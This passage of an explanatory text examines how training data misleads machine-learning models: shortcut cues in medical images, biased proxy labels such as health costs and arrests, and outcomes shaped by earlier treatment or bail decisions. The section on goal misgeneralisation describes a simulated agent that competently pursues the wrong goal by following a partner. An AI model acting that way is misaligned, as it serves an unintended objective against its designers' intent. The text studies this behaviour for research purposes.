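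A dermatologist probably uses the pen or ruler because the lesion already looks suspicious, so these cues, unlike a hospital's metal marker, reflect a doctor's opinion. A model that copies that opinion may look very accurate in a specialist clinic, but it is no use to someone at home with a smartphone, who has no ruler in the picture and has not yet seen a doctor.

### Race, age and sex as cues

A cue can also be a characteristic of the patient. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, showed that networks can identify patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays very accurately. Radiologists cannot do this nearly as well. If a disease is more common in one racial group in the training data, a network could use race to predict the disease, as Zech's network used the hospital.

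Researchers have not established which image features the networks use to predict race. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* tested the same task on ultrasound videos of the heart. The models predicted age and sex accurately, even at other institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not transfer well. The experiments suggest that these predictions were themselves a shortcut, based on other characteristics that differ between racial groups in large samples.

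A network that can detect race may not use it to diagnose disease. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked for signs of such use in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*. They trained 3,456 models on one collection of chest X-rays from Boston, varying the diagnosis, the patient characteristic, the training method and the settings. They measured how much information about age, race and sex each model's internal features contained, and how unequal its errors were between patient groups, concentrating on the errors most likely to delay treatment, such as labelling a sick person's X-ray as clear.

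Models that encoded more demographic information tended to have larger gaps between groups. For age, the correlation was 0.82 when the task was to declare an X-ray clear. This makes it more plausible that the information caused the gaps, but does not prove it.

Several training methods reduced the gaps. One, DANN, trains the network alongside a second model that predicts the patient's group from the network's internal features, and rewards the network when those predictions are wrong. With ordinary training, the rate of missed cases of an enlarged heart differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. DANN and GroupDRO could close that gap while keeping AUC about the same. However, among the models that declare X-rays clear, those with more equal error rates across groups tended to give probabilities whose reliability varied more between groups.

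The team tested the models on X-rays from other hospitals. Models with a high AUC in Boston usually had a relatively high AUC elsewhere, but equal error rates across patient groups in Boston did not reliably carry over. In 5 of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair at the new hospitals, and in 3 more, fairness in Boston was only weakly linked to fairness elsewhere. Another model, trained in California, wrongly cleared men and women at almost the same rate there. On the Boston X-rays, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

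So removing a demographic shortcut can work at the hospital where the developer does it and fail when the model is used elsewhere. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (*Nature Medicine*, 2024) found that the models that encoded the least demographic information were often the fairest at new hospitals. A developer may therefore do better to choose a model on that basis than to pick the one with the smallest fairness gap at the original hospital. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that a simpler measure, altering the training images, also improves fairness and makes race harder to detect.

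Newer systems have the same problem. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, from 2025, used five public collections of chest X-rays to test a model trained on images and text. The model missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients. These gaps were larger than those of board-certified radiologists, and the model encoded more information about race than the radiologists could extract.

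A left-right marker on an X-ray never causes pneumonia, so a model that uses it to predict pneumonia is using a shortcut. Age and sex are harder to judge because they affect the risk of many diseases outside the training data too. A model that uses age may be using a real risk factor, a shortcut, or some of each.

### Searching a dataset for shortcuts

People found the shortcuts above because they suspected them. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) proposes a systematic search called G-AUDIT, which Johns Hopkins University developed with the US Food and Drug Administration. Before anyone trains a diagnostic model, G-AUDIT measures two things about every recorded attribute of the images or patients, such as age, clinic or year.

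Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the label:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y given A)

Here *Y* is the label, *A* is the attribute, and *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In the invented example of the hospital and the clinic, half of all patients have pneumonia, so the uncertainty about a random patient is 1 bit. Knowing the site changes the probability of pneumonia to 90 or 10 per cent and reduces the uncertainty to about 0.47 bits. The utility of the site is therefore about 0.53 bits. G-AUDIT also adjusts this figure for chance.

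Detectability is how well a network can recover the attribute from the image. An attribute that predicts the disease but leaves no trace in the image is harmless, because the diagnostic model cannot use it. If the disease changes how the image looks, a network might infer the attribute from signs of the disease, so G-AUDIT trains separate networks for sick and healthy patients.

The team applied the method to 25,331 images of skin lesions, labelled malignant or benign.

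| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The greatest risks came from properties of the photograph itself. An image's height and width are not medical signs of cancer, but they can reveal which camera or clinic it came from. The networks could recover the original height even after the team had resized every image to the same dimensions.

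The utilities look tiny, so Drenkow and colleagues estimated how much a cue with such low utility could lower a model's performance. They added an artificial, fully visible cue to the images, gave it the same utility as the real attribute during training, and then reversed its link to the disease in the test images. In this worst case, the AUC fell by about 0.2.

They also studied snippets of medical notes in which doctors may have used stigmatising language. The clinical specialty predicted two of the three kinds of language better than the patient's race or sex did. A model that learns the specialty can still treat patients differently by race and sex, because the obstetrics patients were all women and about 95 per cent of the paediatric patients were Black. In intensive-care records, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as the absence of a temperature reading.

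*Data AUDIT* (2023) provides some evidence that the search works. It tested an earlier version of the method on medical images with almost invisible planted cues. In comparisons with hundreds of trained models, the screening reliably found the cues that caused bias.

G-AUDIT can only examine recorded attributes, so it would not find a ruler unless the dataset had a column for rulers. It also cannot distinguish a shortcut from a legitimate sign of disease, since both score highly, so a clinician has to make that judgement. An attribute with a low score can still be a source of problems. If a dataset had almost no patients with dark skin, skin colour would have a utility close to zero, but the model might still fail on those patients.

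### Underspecification and the choice of model

In the invented example, the shortcut beat the lungs on the training data. It does not have to. Let *L* be 1 if the lungs show pneumonia and *H* be 1 if the X-ray comes from the hospital, and suppose the model's score is

score = *a* × *L* + *b* × *H*

Consider a model that scores each patient as *aL* + *bH*, where *L* is the signal of disease in the lungs and *H* is the hospital marker. If every sick patient in the training data came from the hospital and every healthy one from the clinic, *L* and *H* are the same for each patient, so any *a* and *b* that add up to 1 give the same scores. A model with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 uses only the lung signal, while one with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1 uses only the marker. At a new site where *H* is always 0, the first model still works, but the second labels every patient healthy.

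Underspecification occurs when many models fit the same data equally well but behave differently in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed that this happens in practice in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, by training the same models repeatedly and changing only the random numbers used in training. The copies performed about equally well on held-back data but differed on harder tests, such as eye photographs from a camera type absent from the training data. A related problem arises when recidivism models are equally accurate overall but disagree about individual defendants.

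Underspecification weakens the claim that the data alone are to blame. If two models fit the data equally well and only one is harmful, something other than the data determined which one the hospital got, perhaps the network design, the training method or chance. But this could happen only because the data didn't distinguish the two models. A few hundred healthy patients from the hospital and sick ones from the clinic would have shown during training which model relied on the marker.

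In *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues more broadly against blaming the data alone, because design choices can reduce or worsen a bias on the same data. For example, developers often delete many of a network's connections so that it will run on cheaper hardware. Overall accuracy may barely change, but the extra errors fall mostly on unusual examples, which often come from small groups. She adds that nobody can remove every bias from a large dataset, so developers should use the design choices they control to reduce its effects.

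The data and the model's design both contribute to the harm. Shrinking a network would do less harm if those examples were not rare, so the data does seem to be an underlying cause. Zech and colleagues found that a model's behaviour changed when they changed the data but kept the design fixed. Yang and colleagues also changed a model's behaviour, by using a different training method on the same data. A developer who knew about a safer method and could have chosen it therefore can't blame the dataset alone.

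The data are still more to blame in cases like the COVID-19 detectors. DeGrave and colleagues found the same gap with three model designs, and ordinary training did nothing to discourage the models from using a cue that matched the diagnosis perfectly. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) also notes that shortcut learning is not limited to particular designs and that adding data does not necessarily help. Even a better training method needs some information about which cues to ignore. Methods that hide an image's source from the network cannot work properly when the source and the disease match perfectly, because removing information about the source also removes information about the disease.

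### Shortcuts and misgeneralised goals

Goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal, has a similar origin. In one experiment by Shah and colleagues, a simulated agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. It trained alongside an expert that always went in the right order, so "follow the expert" and "visit the spheres in the right order" earned the same reward. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that went in the wrong order, the agent followed the partner and kept losing points, even though the reward was correct throughout.

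An agent that follows the wrong partner is still good at moving around and following. The COVID-19 models were also good at something their training had made useful, identifying which collection an X-ray came from, so their drop in accuracy was not mere incompetence. The main difference is that a classifier gives a wrong answer and stops, whereas an agent can take a long series of actions towards the wrong goal. A doctor can also reject the classifier's answer before anyone acts on it.

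### Whether clinicians notice

That safeguard depends on the doctor recognising a bad answer. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a randomised experiment with 457 US hospital clinicians. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. The researchers deliberately biased some of the AI model's predictions, so that one version, for example, tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, a picture highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

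Without a model, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. Biased predictions lowered their accuracy by about 11 percentage points, or about 9 points when accompanied by an explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations sometimes highlighted parts of the body unrelated to the disease, but most clinicians apparently missed this warning. DeGrave and colleagues learned more from similar visual explanations, but they were looking for shortcuts and could test their suspicions by editing the images, neither of which a doctor can do with a patient waiting.

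These were written cases, and a doctor at the bedside would have more information and more at stake. A smaller study, which did not involve biased models, also found no clear benefit from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes the study, in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent when they saw a model's predictions. Adding a highlighted image raised it to 88.5 per cent, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

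## Labels that record something other than what was meant

A developer who removes every shortcut from a dataset can still train a misaligned model if the labels measure the wrong thing. Developers often have to use proxy labels, such as the cost of a patient's care in place of the need for it, or arrests in place of offending. Measuring need directly would take a thorough examination of every patient, and developers can't observe crimes that the police never hear about.

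### When a proxy is harmless

The label on each case is the intended target plus some gap:

recorded label = intended target + gap

A proxy is harmless if the gap between it and what it stands for is unrelated to the features the model uses and to the group a person belongs to. Suppose a hospital wants to rank patients by how ill they are, and trains a model to predict next year's costs from last year's. If treatment costs about $2,000 per illness for everyone, random variation averages out over many patients and the ranking is roughly right. But if patients who live far away miss appointments, their treatment might cost only $1,500 per illness. A distant patient with four illnesses then costs $6,000, the same as a nearby patient with three. A model that predicts costs perfectly gives both patients the same score, and collecting more data doesn't change this.

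Leaving the patient's address out of the data would not solve this, because last year's low costs already reflect the distance. If no feature reflected distance, the ranking might still be correct. But using the same cost data to compare the model's errors on near and distant patients would give the wrong answer, which is why the condition covers groups as well as features.

*Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) analyzes how the gap between a proxy and the target it stands in for affects linear regression, which predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of features. If the gap is uncorrelated with the features and the target, a regression on the proxy gives the same weights, on average, as a regression on the target. If the gap varies with a feature, the model's errors also vary with that feature.

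### Health costs as a measure of need

The best-known medical case is a commercial algorithm that helps hospitals choose patients for a programme of extra care, with dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Together, all tools of this type are applied to 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the algorithm using a sample of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

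The algorithm predicted each patient's total costs for the next year from a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of predicted costs for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The algorithm predicted cost well for both groups. At the median score, care for Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and care for White patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile they had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients, and across the range of scores their diabetes, blood pressure and kidney function were worse.

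This happened because cost differs from need. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. They had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, though more was spent on their emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, such as difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and doctors treating Black patients differently. They did not establish how much each contributes.

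To measure the effect on selection, the team simulated replacing the healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected at the 97th percentile from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. A hospital should not expect the same result from a better label, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which are not available to any model in advance.

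In a second, more realistic experiment, the team trained three new models in the same way on the same patients. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group chosen by the total-cost model and 26.7 per cent of the group chosen by the chronic-conditions model.

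This comparison passes the counterfactual test. The patients, inputs and training method stayed the same, so only the label can explain why the share of Black patients nearly doubled. Because all the models learned from the same sample, a shortage of Black patients in it can't explain the difference. The one weakness is that the team used its own models rather than retraining the commercial product on that product's national data.

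The usual checks would not have caught the problem, because each new model predicted both its own outcome and the other models' outcomes reasonably well. Doctors did not correct it either. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions, again among patients with similar scores, would have given 26.9 per cent.

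Whether the algorithm was misaligned depends on what its makers wanted. Its stated goal was to find patients with complex health needs, and by that standard it was misaligned. But health systems also run these programmes to save money, and an industry evaluation of ten widely used algorithms measured how well they predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was a reasonable choice, but point out that the programmes do not reduce overall costs. They work mainly by preventing the crises that send patients to hospital. Total cost is therefore a doubtful target even for a manager who cares only about the budget.

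The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. If undiagnosed illness is more common among Black patients, the study understates the difference in need. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a later review, notes that the finding rests on one algorithm at one academic medical centre. The percentages may well differ elsewhere, but the reason for the bias would apply wherever one group receives less care for the same illness.

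### Arrest as a measure of offending

Rearrest and reoffending differ whenever someone commits a crime without being caught, or the police arrest someone who did nothing.

The gap between offences committed and offences recorded can vary by race and neighbourhood. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) cites research on drug dealing in Seattle, where the police concentrated on certain areas and so arrested a larger share of the Black people delivering drugs than of the White people delivering them. It also cites a study that measured speeding from the movement of mobile phones and found that some neighbourhoods received more tickets for the same amount of speeding.

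Many researchers accept that arrests are a poor measure of drug and traffic offences but defend arrests for violent crime as a much better one. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) sets out the evidence for this view. The racial make-up of violent offenders, as victims report it, roughly matches that of people arrested for violence. Several studies of violent crimes known to the police found that officers arrested Black offenders less often than White ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that over-policing inflates Black arrests for violence. Officers also have much less discretion over whether to arrest someone for a serious assault than for possessing drugs.

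These are good reasons to use only arrests for violent crimes, but they do not show that every violent crime is equally likely to lead to an arrest. The police could arrest half of the violent offenders of each race overall, but 80 per cent in one town and 20 per cent in another. A score trained on those arrests could badly underestimate the risk of offenders from the second town.

Fogliato and colleagues examined about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016, each with one victim and one offender. They found that arrest rates varied widely between places and between types of offence. Within a state, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates for murder and rape, but generally arrested White offenders at higher rates for robbery and assault.

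The difference for robbery and assault was largely due to lower arrest rates in places where more of the offenders were Black. The researchers suggest that police may put less effort into solving less serious crimes against Black victims, or that Black communities with a history of mistreatment may cooperate less with police. When they used regression to separate race from other circumstances of a crime, the direction of the effect depended on which crimes they included.

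Violent arrests seem less distorted by race than drug arrests, and any distortion may be in the opposite direction. They still fail the condition for a harmless proxy, because the distortion varies by place and offence. Fogliato and colleagues warn that a risk score trained on such arrests can severely underestimate the risk of some people, such as sex offenders. Their data cannot be used to correct this, partly because the data omit crimes that nobody reported to the police.

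### How an extra feature can make predictions worse

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that giving a model every available feature, which they call the "kitchen sink" approach, can fail when the label is a proxy. Developers often take this approach because they expect useful information to improve the model and useless information to do no harm.

Consider an invented example in which behaviour is the amount of crime a person commits, and policing is 1 in a heavily policed neighbourhood and 0 elsewhere. Suppose that

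past record = behaviour + policing

future arrests = behaviour + 2 × policing

| | Policing | Behaviour | Past record | Future arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in a heavily policed area | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Person in a lightly policed area | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A model that uses only the past record gives both people the same score. A model that also uses the neighbourhood can predict future arrests perfectly, because they always equal the past record plus policing. It gives the first person a 3 and the second a 2, although the second commits twice as much crime. Adding the neighbourhood has replaced a tie with the wrong ranking, but a test against arrest data would show only an improvement.

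People in heavily policed areas can build up the same criminal record with fewer crimes. Among people with the same record, those from the heavily policed area have therefore committed fewer crimes, but they will be arrested more often in the future.

The general result takes a few lines to derive. Let *Y* be the true outcome, *X* the features already in the model and *Z* the feature a developer might add. Take a group of people with the same *X*. The simple model gives all of them the same prediction, *s*, which is the group's average on the proxy. The fuller model gives each person *s* + *d*, where *d* is an adjustment based on *Z*. Since the fuller model also gets the group's average right, the adjustments average to zero. Each person's squared error on the true outcome is

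(*s* + *d* − *Y*)² = (*s* − *Y*)² + *d*² + 2*ds* − 2*dY*

Now average this over the group. The first term on the right is the simple model's error. The term 2*ds* vanishes, because *s* is the same for everyone and *d* averages to zero. For the same reason, the average of *dY* is the covariance of *d* and *Y*, which is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. So

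change in error from adding *Z* = average of *d*² − 2 × covariance of *d* and *Y*

Because the average of *d*² cannot be negative, adding *Z* increases the error when the covariance is zero or negative, unless *Z* leaves every prediction unchanged.

Suppose also that the adjustment is linear, so *d* = *b* × (*Z* − the group's average *Z*). Then *b* has the same sign as the correlation between *Z* and the proxy, and the covariance of *d* and *Y* is *b* times the covariance of *Z* and *Y*. The covariance of *d* and *Y* is therefore negative if, given the other features, *Z*'s correlations with the proxy and with the true outcome have opposite signs. This gives Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' rule, which is to drop a feature that meets this condition.

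In the invented example, the simple model predicts 2.5 for both people, their average number of future arrests. Its squared errors on behaviour are 2.25 and 0.25, an average of 1.25. The fuller model's squared errors are 4 and 0, an average of 2, which is 0.75 higher. The formula gives the same increase. The adjustments are +0.5 and −0.5, so the average of *d*² is 0.25 and the covariance with behaviour is −0.25, and 0.25 − 2 × (−0.25) = 0.75.

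The formula also shows why random noise in a label is harmless. If the proxy is the true outcome plus noise unrelated to the features, the covariance of *d* and *Y* equals the average of *d*², so adding a feature can only reduce the error or leave it unchanged. But the rule does not identify every harmful feature. A feature positively correlated with both outcomes can still increase the error if its correlation with the true outcome is weak, because a feature helps only when the covariance of *d* and *Y* exceeds half the average of *d*².

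No one knows how often this happens in real courts. In a 2023 preprint, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel built a simplified model of arrests in which chance plays a part and policing, unlike in the invented example, has the same effect in both periods. With the other links set to a strength of 0.4, as they chose, their formulas imply that the signs are opposite only while the correlation between neighbourhood and behaviour is below about 0.09, and that leaving out the neighbourhood is the better choice until that correlation reaches about 0.38. A developer who believes that neighbourhood and crime are strongly linked could therefore accept the mathematics and still include the neighbourhood.

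The researchers took records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large US county and simulated who would reoffend under different assumptions. They compared a model that used age and past arrests with one that also used neighbourhood. The simpler model did better if, among people of the same age and record, those from heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend, and worse if they were sufficiently more likely to. Nobody knows which assumption is true, because the data record only arrests.

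The researchers could check the result in medicine, using a synthetic dataset that Obermeyer's team had released to mimic its original patient data. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 features and the other with 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details. At every programme size, the model with fewer features selected more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients. So a hospital that has only cost data can choose patients better by leaving some of its data out of the model.

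### Replacing or correcting the label

Dropping a feature limits the damage from a proxy but doesn't fix the proxy. A model that uses only past records still gives the same score to two people with the same record who behave differently. The Public Safety Assessment leaves out geography, but a person's criminal history can still reflect how heavily the police patrolled their area.

In medicine, developers can often use a better label, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the real target for a small sample of patients if measuring it for every patient is too expensive. The sample may be too small to train a model, but it can show which features improve predictions of the target.

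Developers can also train models on several labels and compare whom each model selects. Comparing Obermeyer's three labels would have shown the hospital that its choice of label mattered, even if nobody knew which was best. This works less well for crime because arrests, charges and convictions all depend on the police finding out about an offence. All three can therefore share the same error, and comparing them may not reveal it.

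Another approach is to model how the label goes wrong. Mikhaeil and colleagues do this for diabetes, where the label records whether a person has been diagnosed. In their model, each person has an unseen level of disease and is diagnosed only when it passes a threshold. The threshold is higher for people without health insurance, whose symptoms must be worse before a doctor finds the disease. The researchers used public health research on undiagnosed cases to adjust for insurance, and got more accurate predictions than from a regression on diagnoses alone.

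In the invented arrest example, a developer who knows that policing adds 1 to a record can subtract it and recover the true behaviour of both people. The neighbourhood, which was harmful as an ordinary feature, is now useful for making this correction. But a developer who thinks policing adds 2 would conclude that the first person commits no crime, and one who thinks it adds nothing would conclude that the two people behave alike. Nobody can tell from arrest data who is right, because all three beliefs can fit the same past and future arrests.

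Mikhaeil and colleagues acknowledge that their version of the arrest model works only if the analyst already has good information about how crime varies with neighbourhood and how crime leads to arrest. People disagree about both. Without that information, the analyst can still try a range of assumptions and see how much the predictions change. If a defendant's rating changes from low to high risk depending on the assumption, a judge should probably know that.

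The missing data also make it difficult to judge a correction. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) argues that critics who say fairness adjustments make COMPAS less accurate are measuring accuracy against rearrest, which is biased. An adjusted score might predict crime better even if it predicts rearrest less well. This is a sound objection to the critics' evidence, but it does not show that the adjusted score is better, because, as the paper notes, reliable data exist only on whom the police arrest, not on who commits crimes.

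### Testing what a score predicts

It may be possible to show that a score predicts something it should not, even when the true outcome is unavailable. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a test of whether a model predicts its stated outcome better than an impermissible one, such as a person's race. Psychologists call this property discriminant validity. For example, a depression questionnaire should not measure anxiety.

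The tester first uses a separate set of cases to convert the model's score into a probability of each outcome. For every person in the test data, the tester then compares how far each probability was from what happened. The starting assumption is that the model predicts the impermissible outcome at least as well as the permitted one, and the model passes only if the data give strong evidence against this. A failure to pass is inconclusive, because the sample may have been too small.

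Coston applied the test to COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. Rearrest within two years was the permitted outcome, though she stresses that it is a poor measure of crime. The impermissible outcomes were being under 25 and being Black. Her concern about age was that COMPAS might do little more than identify young defendants, not that a tool might use age at all.

COMPAS did not pass for either outcome. For age, the p-value was about 1, so there was no evidence that the score predicted rearrest better. For race, it was 0.0255, just above the limit of 0.025, which was stricter than the usual 0.05 because Coston was running two tests. COMPAS would have passed if she had tested only race, so the race result is weak evidence either way.

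The age result is weaker than it looks. COMPAS ranked people slightly better by rearrest (AUC 0.70) than by youth (0.69), so it is odd that age came out so far ahead in the test. This is probably because fewer defendants were under 25 than were rearrested, and rarer outcomes are easier to predict by the test's measure. Suppose 20 per cent of people are young and 50 per cent are rearrested. A model that gives everyone a 20 per cent chance of being young has an average squared error of 0.16, while one that gives everyone a 50 per cent chance of rearrest has an error of 0.25. Coston converts the scores separately for each outcome to avoid misleading differences of this kind, but the conversion does not remove the difference caused by rarity. A fairer comparison would measure how much the score improves, for each outcome, on a model that gives everyone the same chance.

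Even a clear pass would not resolve the difference between being arrested and committing a crime. Coston's sample also excludes defendants who stayed in jail, because they could not be rearrested.

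## Records shaped by earlier decisions

The jailed defendants are missing from Coston's test because a judge's decision removed the outcome that COMPAS is meant to predict, not because their records contain an error. Doctors' decisions affect data too, because a treatment can change the outcome that a hospital records. Once a model is in use, its predictions influence the decisions that produce the next round of data, so a later version may learn from the effects of an earlier one.

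### Treatment hidden in the outcome

In the mid-1990s, a large project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Gregory Cooper and colleagues published an evaluation of the methods in 1997. Oddly, one system that produced readable rules learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients, according to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015).

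The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that they died less often than average. Without it they would have been at much higher risk. Some invented death rates show how this misleads a model:

| | Intensive care | Treated at home |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 5% | 20% |
| No asthma | 4% | 10% |

A hospital might give intensive care to all its patients with asthma, treat everyone else at home, and record death rates of 5 per cent for the asthmatic patients and 10 per cent for the others. A model that learns these rates perfectly will rank the asthmatic patients as being at lower risk. If the hospital then treats them at home, where 20 per cent of them would die, deaths per 1,000 asthmatic patients will rise from 50 to 200.

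More records from the same hospital would only confirm the pattern, although every death in them would be correctly labelled. They would show each patient's risk under the care that patient received, but the hospital needs to know the risk at home. The data cover only two of the four cells in the table.

Whether the model is wrong therefore depends on its use. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) considers such a model good for a health insurer that wants to predict what will happen to patients under the usual care, but says it needs repair before a doctor uses it to choose a treatment.

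The project's most accurate model was a neural network, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a visible weight. Testing the network on held-back patients could not reveal the asthma problem, because those patients had received the same care. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk by Caruana, the team noticed the problem only because they could read it in the rules of the less accurate rule-based system. The project's doctors thought the pattern was probably real and suggested that intensive care explained it.

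The researchers assumed that the network had learned that asthma lowers risk. They could have corrected it for asthma, but they could not see what else needed correcting. Pregnant women may also have received aggressive care, in which case the network would have recommended treating them at home. The team chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could find the weight for asthma and change it.

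Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, and trained a model that adds up a separate risk curve for each feature, plus a few for pairs of features. The model learned the asthma pattern again. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the researchers suspect has the same cause. Readability did not reduce performance on these data. The model's AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which is much harder to inspect.

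Even with a readable model, someone has to know enough to spot a harmful rule. Doctors recognised the asthma rule as dangerous, but nobody has established whether the chest-pain rule is. Correcting a rule also takes knowledge from outside the data. In the invented example, deleting the asthma term would give asthmatic patients roughly the same predicted risk as everyone else, about 10 per cent, which is half their true risk at home. A doctor would have to add the remaining risk. Removing asthma from a neural network's inputs might not achieve even that, because the network could partly infer asthma from wheezing, which was also in the data.

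Randomly assigning similar asthmatic patients to intensive care or home treatment would supply the missing data, but Caruana and colleagues point out that randomising care in this way is usually unethical. Records of each patient's treatment can help if hospitals treat similar patients differently, for example because one intensive care unit is often full. A model could then estimate the risk at home separately from the risk in intensive care. If every asthmatic patient receives intensive care, researchers cannot learn from the records alone what would happen without it.

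### Outcomes that nobody could see

With bail, the earlier decision determines whether an outcome exists, because only a released defendant can miss court. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It also occurs in medicine when a doctor decides whom to test for a disease, because a model can learn only from the patients who had the test.

Suppose 100 young defendants have the same charge and criminal record. The judge notices gang tattoos on 40 of them and jails those 40. Of the 60 she releases, 6 miss court. A model trained on the released defendants, using only their charges and records, estimates a 10 per cent risk for all such defendants. But if 20 of the 40 in jail would also have missed court, the risk for the whole group is 26 per cent, and a court that relied on the model to release all 100 would see 26 miss court instead of the expected 10.

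*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on risk scores and judges. It gives tattoos and expressions of remorse as examples of information available to judges but not to algorithms. It finds that studies validating risk scores often pay too little attention to how the observed outcomes came about.

A statistician might try to correct the sample by giving extra weight to released defendants who resemble the jailed ones. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that such corrections often fail even when the data include everything the judge knew. One reason is that judges may never release certain kinds of defendant, which leaves nobody to give extra weight to. The paper proposes using experts' decisions as additional labels where they consistently agree. This might have worked well in the pneumonia case, because doctors consistently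 treated asthma as dangerous. In court, it could also teach a model any mistake most judges share.

### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Because some judges release more defendants than others, researchers can compare a model's decisions with a judge's. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) calls this method contraction. Suppose two judges each hear the cases of 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss court. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 miss court. From the lenient judge's 90, a researcher hypothetically jails the ten to whom the model gives the highest predicted risk. If only 11 of the remaining 80 missed court, the model has done better than the strict judge while jailing the same number of people. The researcher doesn't have to guess what a jailed defendant would have done, because the lenient judge released all 90.

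*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to bail in New York City. The data covered 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 73.6 per cent of them. The team trained a model to predict who would miss court, the only risk that state law allowed judges to consider. Courts record missed hearings directly, so this label matches its target more closely than arrest records match offending.

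Judges released 48.5 per cent of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1 per cent, and 56.3 per cent of those released missed court. Stricter judges did not jail such defendants first, which suggests that judges had misjudged the risk rather than knowingly accepted it. Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, stricter judges jailed an extra 13 per cent of defendants and had 18.7 per cent fewer missed hearings. They could have achieved the same reduction by jailing only an extra 6.3 per cent, in order of predicted risk.

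The best-known estimates come from simulating a larger change, in which the model makes all the decisions. Missed hearings would fall by about 25 per cent with the same number of people in jail, or the number in jail could fall by about 42 per cent with no increase in missed hearings. In a national dataset of felony defendants, where the model predicted missed hearings or rearrest, the corresponding figures were 18.8 and 24.5 per cent.

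The comparison between judges rests on two main assumptions. The first is that cases are assigned to judges at random, at least among cases at the same courthouse, on the same day of the week and in the same period. Defendants' recorded characteristics did not vary with the judge's leniency, which supports this assumption, though nobody can check the unrecorded ones. The second is that lenient judges are no better than others at spotting risky defendants, since otherwise the model would get credit for their skill. The team presents evidence that they were no better.

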